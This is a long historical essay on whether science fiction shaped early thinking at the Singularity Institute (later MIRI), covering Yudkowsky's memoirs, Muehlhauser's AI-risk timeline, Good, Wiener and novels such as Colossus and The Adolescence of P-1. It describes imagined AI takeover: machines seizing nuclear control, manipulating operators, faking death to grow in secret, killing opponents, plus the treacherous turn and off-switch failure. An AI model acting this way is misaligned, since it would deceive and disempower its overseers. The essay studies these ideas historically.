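# Science fiction in the early thinking of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

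## The Singularity Institute and the question of what its founders read

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does research and public outreach meant to prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to treat the alignment of superintelligent AI, or how to make such a system act on human values, as a technical problem. Very few researchers had written about that problem in the 1990s, but novelists had been writing about it, or something near it, for decades, and some of the people around the institute grew up on their books. This does not show that the ideas came from the books, and the order of events matters a good deal in judging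 whether they did.

### Terms the founders used

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of a superintelligence: a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Burden (2023) points out in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that Bostrom deliberately left open what such a mind would run on.

The argument that a smarter-than-human machine might arrive suddenly goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that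 the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

"Singularity" has had several meanings. The mathematician John von Neumann used it in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, popularized it in a 1993 essay, where it meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and humans can no longer predict what will happen. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later predicted that the Singularity would occur in 2045. Yudkowsky complains on his website that the word has picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations" since the institute began. He distinguishes three schools of thought that use it (accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion) and advises his readers to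 forget the word. So someone who wrote about the Singularity on a mailing list in 1998 may have meant something narrower than a reader would now expect.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human lifespan, intelligence and other capacities. Yudkowsky became a transhumanist as a boy, which helps explain why he at first thought superintelligence would be good.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans as it grows more capable. The capital letter marks a technical use. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought a benevolent machine would need. A self-improving system rewrites itself, so its goals could change. Yudkowsky's website addresses this problem with an example about Gandhi. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to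 kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not currently want people killed. For the same reason, a mind that can modify itself precisely should tend to keep the motives it started with. This is reassuring if those motives are good but alarming if they are not, since the goals of the first mind able to improve itself might then determine the whole future.

### From haste to caution

The three founders set up the institute on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote in a strategy update that the institute's original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a mind more intelligent than a human would also be more moral.

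Yudkowsky explained how he came to believe this, and how he stopped, in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008, which refer to his earlier selves in the third person and by year. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, the Yudkowsky of 1997 believes that any superintelligence would know what was right better than humans do, and would do it. He reasoned that if life had no meaning and nothing was right, no choice was better than any other, so he could ignore that possibility and plan only for the case in which life did have meaning. The older Yudkowsky thinks his mistake was to equate, without examining the assumption, what is right with what an argument could compel every possible mind to accept. The belief led to a plan to get "any superintelligence, as fast as possible", as he puts it in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, preferably through a kind of Manhattan Project that tried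 every approach at once.

In 2000 Yudkowsky thought of a small objection: some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life was meaningless, and so have a motive to back a rival project that respected this wish. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, was probably one of them. So Yudkowsky began to think about how to write a fallback morality into a machine. Through 2001 Friendly AI remained a contingency plan added to the old strategy, and he still expected the institute to start programming as soon as it had enough money. He broke with that strategy in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalls looking back at his 1997 proposals, seeing what they would really have done, and concluding that he had to stop until he knew it was safe to continue.

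On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, however, the institute gave its main purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline*. Burden also writes that Yudkowsky founded it to build safe advanced AI. The contradiction is probably smaller than it seems, because a charity files its annual return after the year has ended, and by April 2001, when the institute began to accept donations, Yudkowsky had released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*. He also changed his mind twice, and short histories tend to treat the two changes as one. During 2000 and 2001 he came to think that safety needed deliberate work. He decided only at the end of 2002 that this work had to come before any building. The word "Friendly" on a tax form is therefore evidence that he had accepted the need for safety work, but not that he had stopped wanting to hurry. Bourgon dates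 the institute's own change to around 2003, the year it also cancelled Flare, a programming language it had been developing for AI.

This chronology suggests that stories of robot revolt were not enough to teach Yudkowsky that AI could be dangerous. He had read a great deal of science fiction as a child, and murderous machines are common in the genre, yet until 2000 he assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. Fiction more plausibly explains the haste, since a page of Vinge converted him to the cause in 1996.

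The institute kept "Singularity" in its name for a decade after it stopped trying to hasten the singularity. MIRI (2013) announced the present name on 30 January of that year, after Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The two organisations wanted to avoid being confused with each other. The institute had also asked researchers for their opinions, and some said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". Burden and the *Timeline* both misdate the change to 2012, a small error, but secondary histories of this subject contain others like it.

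### The founding generation and what it could have read

Three people founded the institute, but its early thinking came from a wider circle that argued on the same mailing lists, and "founders" here means that whole circle. The main lists were the Extropians list, begun in 1991, and SL4, which Yudkowsky started in 2000. The circle included Bostrom, who in 2005 became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; the researcher Anders Sandberg, who later joined him there; the economist Robin Hanson; and the AI developer Ben Goertzel.

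Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom came to the subject in different ways, so evidence that a novel influenced Yudkowsky is not evidence about the other two. Hanson, who is twenty years older than Yudkowsky, moved to California in 1984 and joined a group of software developers and futurists. Through them he met the engineer Eric Drexler, who showed him a draft of *Engines of Creation*, a non-fiction book about molecular machines. Bostrom joined the Extropians list in 1995 and learned there about uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer so that it runs as software.

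Apart from novels, there was little for any of them to read on the subject, and little of it was rigorous. Burden calls most of the thought on the subject before 2000 extremely speculative, and quotes Turing's admission in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". In 1970, Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications of superintelligent machines by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose, but nobody created one for two decades. Some of what appeared in the 1990s came from members of the mailing lists. Hanson wrote on the economics of uploads from 1994, and Bostrom published "How Long Before Superintelligence?" in 1998.

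As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could discern, there were no major works to cite. This was an overstatement, since dozens of relevant papers and chapters were scattered through computer science, philosophy and popular books on AI. But nobody had gathered them into a field, and a self-taught teenager outside any university was probably much more likely to come across a paperback by Vinge. Fiction could plausibly have filled the gap in the literature, but whether a particular story did so must be established case by case.

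### What it takes to show that a story mattered

Discussions of science fiction and AI often confuse three claims: that a story contained an idea, that a founder read the story, and that the founder's view came from it. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

Showing that a story contained an idea requires only the text and its date. But the text must contain that idea rather than a similar one, and hindsight makes such matches look closer than they are. The orthogonality thesis, for example, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom proposed it against the presumption that more intelligent systems would naturally acquire better goals, which is more or less what Yudkowsky believed in 1997. A story about a robot that rebels because its owners enslaved it does not illustrate the thesis, since the robot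 wants something very human. Similarly, a story about a brilliant computer depicts an intelligence explosion only if the computer uses its intelligence to make a more intelligent one.

Evidence that a founder read a story must come from the founder's own words or a witness, not from the story's fame. It should preferably include a date, because a book first read in 2005 cannot explain an opinion from 1998. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of Yudkowsky's autobiographical essays, takes its title and opening quotation from a villain in E. E. Smith's Lensman novels, a series of old space operas. This shows that Yudkowsky knew the novels by 2008, but not when he read them. He chose the quotation to mock his younger self, which doesn't suggest that he got an opinion about AI from Smith.

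Showing that the founders' reading influenced them is much harder than showing what they read. Good evidence would be a founder's statement, made near the time, that a certain passage had changed his mind, together with a change in what he wrote next. Even then, he might have reached the same idea through I. J. Good's article, or through somebody on the mailing list who had read the same novel. People already drawn to an idea also look for stories about it, so a founder may have read many such stories because he already held the belief.

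Yudkowsky's own unfinished science fiction story is an unusually clear case. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says that trying to write it broke his attachment to humanlike minds. The plot involved a mindless physical effect that forced a certain outcome to occur. If C had to happen, then B, which led to C, had to happen earlier, and A before that. He had previously thought of human intelligence and natural selection as a pair of opposites, but this third case made him ask what all three had in common. He concluded that each confines the future to a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. An AI built as such a process would steer the world towards whatever its makers had specified, without any wisdom to correct their mistakes. Although the story prompted this generalisation, anyone can examine the argument without knowing about the story.

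### Memoirs, reading lists, citations and archives

Memoirs are the main evidence for influence, because little else bears on why someone changed his mind, but they are unreliable about dates. Yudkowsky wrote his between six and twelve years after the events. He admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he can't stand reading his old writing, that people who were present had already corrected him once, and that he is unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year". A reader who remembered the period replied that most of it had happened about a year earlier. Yudkowsky also wrote the essays to teach people how to give up a mistaken belief, and a story of long folly followed by sudden awakening suits that lesson. The current wording is not entirely reliable either. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* now describes Yudkowsky's plans in 2001 for what "MIRI" would do, but the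 institute only took that name in 2013, so somebody has edited the essay since then.

Yudkowsky also disowns his early writing, calling everything he dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". He is rejecting the theories in these texts, which are still useful as evidence. They are a better record than the memoirs of what he had read and admired by 1999, because he wrote them before he knew how things would turn out.

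Yudkowsky's old "Bookshelf" page, from around 2000, is part of this disowned material and is marked obsolete. The list dates from close to the events, but its recommendations are weak evidence of influence, because people recommend books for many reasons and the list does not show when he read them. Later recollection is a poor substitute. In January 2010, when asked for the best books he had read since 1999, including fiction, he named textbooks on AI and statistics, a popular book about biases and a work of philosophy. He mentioned fan fiction but no published novel, and apologised that he could not easily produce such lists from memory.

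A citation is firmer evidence than a memoir, as far as it goes, but a missing citation proves almost nothing in Yudkowsky's case. *Creating Friendly AI* hardly cited even the most closely related scientific work. An author who wants researchers to take him seriously also has a reason to cite Good's article and leave out the novel. The formal papers may well understate fiction's influence, while memoirs may overstate it for the sake of a good scene.

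The mailing list archives are the closest thing to an ideal historical source, because they hold dated messages from many people, written while the participants were still forming their views. Where an archive and a memoir disagree about the order of events, the archive should normally be preferred. However, people on a list write for an audience, and nobody reports every book they read. Essays on personal websites can look just as contemporary but are much less reliable. Yudkowsky wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996 and kept revising it, and a later version mentions the Singularity Institute, which did not exist until 2000. Without an older copy for comparison, a sentence from that essay is safe evidence only for the date of the last revision.

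## Stories and scientific essays about machine takeover before 1990

Before 1990, stories about machine takeover were interspersed with scientific arguments that it could happen, so the institute's founders may not have met the idea in fiction first. The most useful guide to the order of events is Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), which he compiled while he led the institute. It is a timeline of new ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe, from 1863 to 1993, and it covers plays and novels as well as scientific work. Muehlhauser left out arguments about whether AI was possible and forecasts of its arrival, and he called the list incomplete.

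Muehlhauser's timeline has thirteen dated entries. Four begin with fiction: Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands*, D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* and Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*. The other nine begin with non-fiction: an essay by the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, lectures by von Neumann and by Turing, three works by Good, an article by Julius Lukasiewicz, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Vinge's 1993 essay.

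| Year | New idea | First source listed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Machines will displace humans, who should destroy them first | Butler | Essay |
| 1921 | Robots could exterminate humanity | *R.U.R.* | Play |
| 1947 | Simple rules fail to capture what people value | *With Folded Hands* | Novelette |
| 1948–49 | Complex machines could build more complex ones | Von Neumann | Lectures |
| 1951 | Takeover could come soon after machines think | Turing | Lecture |
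| 1959 | Intelligence explosion; machines need the aim of serving people | Good | Research report |
| 1966 | Arms race for superintelligence, ending in a single world power | *Colossus* | Novel |
| 1970 | An off switch may not work, so motivation matters | Good | Article |
| 1974 | People cannot predict what a superintelligence would do | Lukasiewicz | Article |
| 1977 | Hidden growth, resource-seeking and betrayal | *The Adolescence of P-1* | Novel |
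| 1982 | Build a superintelligence first, then ask it about ethics | Good | Paper |
| 1988 | Hurry towards AI in order to survive other threats | Moravec | Book |
| 1993 | Physical confinement will not hold a superintelligence | Vinge | Essay |

By this count, ideas appeared first in non-fiction about twice as often as in fiction. The count is crude because some entries contain one idea and others three or four, and because several attributions change when checked against the original texts, some in favour of the scientists and some in favour of the storytellers.

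### From Butler to Turing

Butler's essay "Darwin Among the Machines" applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He wrote that people were giving machines increasing power to regulate themselves, and that this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He predicted that humans would become the inferior race over the ages, and recommended destroying every machine immediately. Nine years later he worked the argument into a novel, *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines for this reason. In the novel, too, the takeover is only a prediction, made in a treatise that the Erewhonians have read.

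In *R.U.R.*, Čapek turned the prediction into a plot. His robots, artificial workers made of something like flesh, rise up and kill everyone but one man. Muehlhauser lists the play for the idea that robots could destroy humanity, which adds little to Butler. A less famous part of the plot has aged better. Universities petition the manufacturer to restrict production, but its shareholders refuse, and governments want more robots for their armies. Čapek thus gave a reason why people might keep making robots after being warned. Muehlhauser does not mention this, and dates the idea of a military race to 1966.

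In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester, Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Muehlhauser quotes this sentence in his timeline but stops before Butler's name, omitting Turing's reference to the novel.

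Turing's reference to *Erewhon* shows that he knew the book and thought it apt, but not that he got the idea of machine takeover from it. He had already given his reasons for expecting a takeover, and Butler provided a familiar picture of one.

### Wiener and the monkey's paw

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), relied on stories much more than Turing did. In a 1949 passage quoted by Vice, he compared machines that learn to a genie in a bottle. He wrote that the genie would not willingly go back once it was out, and that nobody had reason to expect it to be well disposed. In 1959 he turned the comparison into an argument in a Chicago lecture, which *Science* published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

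Wiener began with Butler's prediction that machines might take control. Many people, he said, flatly denied it because they believed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. He answered with the example of a checkers program that, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it. He also argued that machines act faster than people can follow, so even if their makers could eventually understand everything a machine did, they might not understand it in time to turn it off before it did damage.

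Wiener said that fairy tales about magic assume it is literal-minded, and he thought machines would be too. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from his son's factory then tells him that the machinery has killed the young man and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped making bottles six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points while the nation was destroyed, if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted.

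Wiener then stated the principle without reference to magic. If two agencies that are foreign to each other pursue a common purpose, but one has told the other only part of that purpose, the results will be bad. If the machine is too fast to interrupt, nobody can correct them. Its users should therefore be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

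In this case the stories clearly came before the scientific argument, some of them by centuries, and a scientist said openly that he was using them. They were folk tales and a horror story, though, not science fiction. The argument also explains why the harm occurs, which the tales do not. Jacobs gives no reason why the paw should kill the son rather than arrange a legacy from a distant uncle. The bottle factory goes wrong because the instruction specifies output and leaves out everything else the owner cares about.

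Wiener includes the *Arabian Nights* story of the fisherman and the genie among his tales of literal-minded magic, but it fits less well than the others because the genie has vowed to kill whoever frees him. A designer would have to guard against such hostility differently than against overly literal obedience.

Muehlhauser's timeline has no entry for Wiener. Adding one would give the list its clearest example of a scientist reasoning from fiction, though it would not change the date of the idea, which Muehlhauser credits to *With Folded Hands* in the 1947 entry.

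### Good's explosion and the stories he did not name

Muehlhauser's entries on the intelligence explosion all come from lectures and reports. Von Neumann argued in 1948 and 1949 that automata below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that can become "explosive". He was thinking more of reproduction and evolution than of intelligence, so Muehlhauser fairly calls this argument a precursor.

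Good came closer in 1951, in a review of a book by the physicist D. R. Hartree. He suggested that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it could do its own programming. He made the full argument, and used the word "explosion", in a report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), forty years before the institute existed. He wrote there that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

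I. J. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, cites three earlier works for the idea of an intelligence explosion, all of them his own non-fiction: the review, the IBM report and a 1962 essay. But after saying that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, Good calls it curious that "this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". He adds that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

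Good could trace the argument through his own publications, so he did not need to borrow it in 1965. But he also thought that storytellers had made the point more often than scientists had. He did not say which storytellers, and by "this point" he might have meant the explosion, the need for control, or both. If he was right, 1959 is the date of an early non-fiction statement, and the timeline should include an earlier story.

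Good describes one story, without giving its title or author, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He treats this as a practical objection and answers that the machine could keep its job by acquiring new equipment and gradually improving itself "out of all recognition". *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) raises the same objection and gives nearly the same answer, but it refers to a selfish machine and mentions no story. Good may have known the story by then and left it out, or come across it afterwards.

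I. J. Good thought that highly intelligent people, including his colleagues, could overlook the intelligence explosion. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if such a machine could be built at all, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent.

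In another warning of 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing said that even if people kept the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He left open whether turning off the power would work. In 1970 Good explained how it could fail. The machine could recommend who should operate it, choosing older men who had no fear of losing their jobs and asking for them to be well paid. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

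In Good's scenario the machine doesn't have to fight anyone, and each step looks like reasonable advice. That makes it a better argument than most stories of robot revolt, although in form it is a very short story itself. Fiction and argument are hard to separate here, since Good had no machine to observe and had to invent a sequence of events. His scenario is an argument because a critic can challenge each step, for instance by asking why anybody would let a machine choose its own operators.

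Good also anticipated the 1974 entry, in which Muehlhauser credits Lukasiewicz with the idea that merely intelligent people cannot foresee what an ultraintelligent machine would do. Good began his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Lukasiewicz's passage opens with a slightly softened version of that sentence. A few lines later, Good says that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

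### *Colossus*

D. F. Jones, who by some accounts was a commander in the Royal Navy during the Second World War, published *Colossus* in 1966. Its hero, Charles Forbin, builds a computer to run the nuclear defences of the United States of North America. The president is eager to hand responsibility for them to the machine, but Forbin is uneasy. When a worried colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists, Forbin answers that it should be required reading for everybody else, as Dellinger (2019) recounts in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*.

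The Soviet Union then announces a similar machine, Guardian. Colossus asks to communicate with it, which alarms Forbin because the computer "shouldn't be able to ask at all", according to Hachette Australia's page for *Colossus*. His team tries to stop or slow the contact and fails. The two computers link themselves into one, which controls the nuclear weapons of both sides and so can dictate policy to the world. Kirkus Reviews (1967) noted that nobody can touch Colossus, let alone turn it off. It puts Forbin under house arrest, executes saboteurs, destroys Los Angeles, and predicts that he will come to respect and love it, but Forbin says he never will.

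Muehlhauser lists *Colossus* for two ideas: that a military race could hasten machine takeover, and that the likely end is what Bostrom later called a singleton, a world in which one decision-maker holds supreme power. He describes the plot as a race in which one of the computers "self-improves enough to take control of the planet". In Dellinger's summary, the decisive events are the link between the machines and their control of the missiles. A much stupider computer with the same weapons and protection could have made many of the same threats. The novel therefore illustrates the danger of handing over irrevocable power better than it illustrates an intelligence explosion.

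Good also anticipated the central event of *Colossus*, the merger of the two machines, by four years. In his 1962 essay he imagined that America and Russia would build the first two ultraintelligent machines. He wrote that the machines need not come into conflict. They could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this "a possible route to world government" and added a joke, "Oracles of the world unite!" Good favoured the merger and wanted there to be only one such machine, under the United Nations. Jones added the suspicion that the machines' agreement might be bad for everybody else. He may never have seen the essay, as two people could easily have thought of joining an American computer to a Russian one during the Cold War.

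Beneath the novel, Muehlhauser quotes a non-fiction source from the same year that also describes the race. In it, Cade argued that building a superhuman machine would take a major national effort, and that a government that had paid for one would want to use it for major decisions. Restricting the machine's information would make its advice poor, but leaving the information unrestricted would in effect surrender the country to the machine. A country led by such a machine would soon dominate the others, so each would have to surrender to a machine of its own or submit to a rival that had. Cade expected this to end in a single supreme authority over the Earth.

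Jones's characters hand over control because one president is keen to be rid of it, while in Cade's version even reluctant governments would have to hand it over. A critic could deny that advice improves so sharply with unrestricted data, or that the advantage would be large enough to compel every government to give up control. A critic would find much less to dispute in the novel, because a different president could have refused.

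### *The Adolescence of P-1*

In Ryan's 1977 novel, Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes a program that breaks into mainframe computers, copies itself, and follows telephone links to the next machine. It remembers its failures and adjusts its later attacks. He adds features to help it avoid detection, and it takes over more than 114 systems on its first day, according to Kirkus Reviews. Burgess then tries to kill it, and when it stops responding, he believes he has succeeded.

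P-1 has only gone quiet. Three years later it contacts Burgess at work, in fluent English, having spread through nearly every computer in the United States. It has concluded that power failures and human beings are its main weaknesses. It wants a new kind of memory large enough to hold its whole mind, and gives Burgess the money to develop it. When an investigator threatens P-1, it crashes his plane by falsifying a flight controller's screen. Soldiers eventually attack the building that houses P-1, and Burgess dies trying to stop them. P-1 blows up the building. Months later, Burgess's widow types P-1's name at a terminal in Waterloo and gets a reply.

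Muehlhauser finds three later concepts in this plot. P-1 improves its own intelligence. It seeks resources and self-preservation, as agents with very different goals would under the theory of instrumental convergence. It also fakes its own death to grow in secret, in preparation for what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while weak and moves against people once strong.

P-1 improves itself, though it depends on human engineers and better hardware. Instrumental convergence fits the story only in part. According to that theory, a machine with some unrelated goal, such as proving theorems, would come to want resources and survival as means to it. But Burgess wrote the program solely to acquire more computers and avoid detection, instructions that P-1 later compares to hunger and fear. The theory better fits P-1's later plans, when it considers how it might lose power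 and looks for a safe place to live.

The feigned death is the closest match of the three, and Muehlhauser lists nothing earlier that resembles it. But P-1 hides from its maker rather than winning his trust by pretending to be obedient. It returns to recruit him, not to destroy humanity, and near the end it agrees to let the soldiers in to save lives. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Ryan stresses that P-1 has to decide the proper thing to do and moves towards adulthood, as the title implies. A mind that grows more responsible as it grows more powerful is much closer to what Yudkowsky believed in 1997 than to the theories Muehlhauser reads into the book.

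### Priority and influence

The main weakness of the timeline, which both novels show, is that it labels old plots with terms from later theory. Muehlhauser wrote it in 2012 with that theory available to him, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was not published until 2014. The labels make the plots look more like arguments than they are. A reader in 1977 could have enjoyed Ryan's book without concluding anything about machines with other goals.

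Muehlhauser's choice of entries also skews the list. A commenter accused him of cherry-picking, saying that most qualified people doubted the whole scenario and that the list included none of them. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised it before 1993, and the commenter replied that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. That is a fair point, and it means the list cannot show how widely people held any of these views. Muehlhauser also left out *The Terminator*, the 1984 film that another reader called most people's idea of AI risk, because it had introduced nothing new. That rule suits a history of who had each idea first, but not a history of influence, because a film that repeats an old idea to millions of people may matter more than the obscure report in which it first appeared.

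The timeline shows only what the founders could have read. It contains no evidence that Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Hanson had read *Colossus* or *The Adolescence of P-1* when they formed their views. They could also have learned some of the same things from non-fiction. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec conceded that intelligent machines threaten human existence but argued for hurrying towards them, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would destroy a culture that had not grown fast enough. His reason for haste was different from the young Yudkowsky's, but it was in print eight years before Yudkowsky's conversion.

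On 1 April 2012, a reader asked Muehlhauser, who posted under the name lukeprog, whether the search had been worth his time. He answered that a history of this kind can reduce hero worship and show how often people reach the same conclusion independently. He wrote that there had also been a remote chance of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but "This did not turn out to be the case". By 2012, the head of the institute therefore already knew every idea in this literature that he thought good. His remark is consistent with his colleagues having inherited those ideas from Good, Wiener and the novelists, but they could also have worked them out again for themselves.

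## Pournelle, Heinlein and van Vogt: confidence in technology and trained intelligence

Muehlhauser's timeline includes none of the books that Yudkowsky has named as childhood influences, and few of them are about dangerous machines. He took from some of them a confidence that people who oppose new technology are usually wrong, which helps explain why he was in such a hurry in the late 1990s. He took from others the idea that people can train themselves to think much better than they do, and this clearly influenced the essays about rationality that the institute later published.

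### Pournelle, Regis and the case for technology

Jerry Pournelle was a science fiction writer, but the book of his that Yudkowsky remembers best is *A Step Farther Out*, a work of non-fiction that he read at nine. In *Raised in Technophilia*, an autobiographical essay from 2008, Yudkowsky calls it a major childhood influence. He describes the book as a reply to Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome, who had warned that the Earth was running out of resources, and to people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence.

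He came away seeing scientists and engineers, whose work had raised living standards and made possible luxuries such as democracy and the end of slavery, on one side, and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines on the other. He also despised the people in between, who said that technology was good if properly regulated and set up committees to show how careful they were. He learned this outlook from Pournelle and also from his father, who used to say that under the present system, somebody would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry.

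In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought much of this was right, and defended it with the example of drug regulation. The United States largely kept out thalidomide, so only 17 American children were born with malformations from it, against about 10,000 worldwide. But he cited an estimate that slow approval of new drugs prevents 5,000 casualties a year in the United States and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000, because patients die waiting for drugs that work. Unlike the victims of a bad drug, these patients go unnoticed.

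This argument is reasonable for drugs, because people survive a mistake and can withdraw the product. It does not carry over to a technology whose first serious accident might kill everyone. The historical record cannot contain an example of such an accident, because nobody would be left to record it.

Pournelle may have supplied the attitude, but Yudkowsky's first career plan probably came from Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a journalist's account of cryonics, space colonies and similar schemes. On 29 November 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he had read it when he was about ten or eleven, after three or four years of reading science fiction, and that it was his first real introduction to "transformational technology in the here-and-now". The moral, he wrote, was that it all starts with *Space Cadet*, a Heinlein novel for teenagers. At eleven,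 he recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he expected to spend his life on nanotechnology, building materials and machines atom by atom. Regis had written about Drexler's work on nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky read the book at about the age when he had this plan.

A month later Yudkowsky joked on the list that people had to read, in the right order, the books that had changed his life. Regis came first, while the reader was still too young to "revolt at the lack of complexity". Next came Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, for an understanding of AI, and then a collection by Vinge, which would turn the reader into a fanatic. Damien Sullivan had read all three in a different order and had not become a fanatic.

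Pournelle does not appear in that sequence. He is also not on the list of books for a very bright ten-year-old that Yudkowsky posted in September 2001, which includes Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. The only evidence that *A Step Farther Out* mattered so much is therefore a memoir written about twenty years after Yudkowsky read the book. The evidence for Drexler is even weaker, just a recommendation from 2001.

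He could also have absorbed this optimism from the people around him. The *Extropian Principles reading list*, posted in October 1997, included among its ten core books works by Drexler and Regis, Moravec's *Mind Children*, and *The Ultimate Resource*, in which the economist Julian Simon attacked predictions of scarcity that Pournelle also attacked. The historian Patrick McCray (2012) finds this optimism more generally among promoters of space colonies, nanotechnology and AI. He writes that they expected technology to bring desirable social change and rarely asked whether anyone needed it.

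### The nanotechnology debate

Yudkowsky says his optimism first weakened in "1997 or 1998", when he noticed other enthusiasts saying foolish things about how easy nanotechnology would be to manage. He remembers people trusting in impregnable walls of diamond, and he remembers replying that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. He was very probably thinking of an exchange from late August 1997, preserved in the Extropians list archive, in which he makes this point to Anders Sandberg.

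They were arguing about "goo", a mass of tiny machines that copy themselves and consume whatever they touch. Grey goo is created by accident, while black goo is a weapon. Sandberg thought that defence would be easier than attack, and he sketched a system modelled on the immune system. Diamond walls would divide a city into compartments, sensors in the walls would detect a breach, and the city would seal off the infected section. It would then release very simple machines that stuck to the attackers and clogged them. These would be quicker to make than the goo, which had to reproduce, break in and defend itself.

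On 28 August Yudkowsky replied that an attacker did not need to be subtle. Goo surrounding a city would have unlimited material, while the city's supply was limited. The goo could set off nuclear weapons against the walls and eat the debris, repeatedly, until the city was "the size of an apple core". He admitted that his mental picture came partly from Conway's Game of Life, a computer simulation in which one stray particle can wreck an enormous structure, and that real molecules are much sturdier. But he thought it "entirely possible that, on any planet, the black goo wins". He proposed moving everyone off the Earth into separate space colonies before anybody released the technology.

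Carl Feynman (1997), another member of the list, made the best objection in *Goo prophylaxis*. He doubted that anyone could leap from present technology to machines made of diamond. Engineers would first have to work with several weaker materials, each requiring thousands of "genius-years" of work, and nobody could do all that alone and in secret. By the time diamond weapons existed, the world would have years of practice in fighting with the earlier kinds.

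Feynman was answering Bostrom, who expected the first country with nanotechnology to dominate the world. In another message on the 28th, Yudkowsky worried that because the machines copy themselves, more than a hundred powers might eventually have them, which would be like giving each one a nuclear arsenal. "We'd be doomed. QED," he wrote. Feynman's argument is less effective against this danger, because slow progress would allow time to prepare but would not keep cheap weapons scarce.

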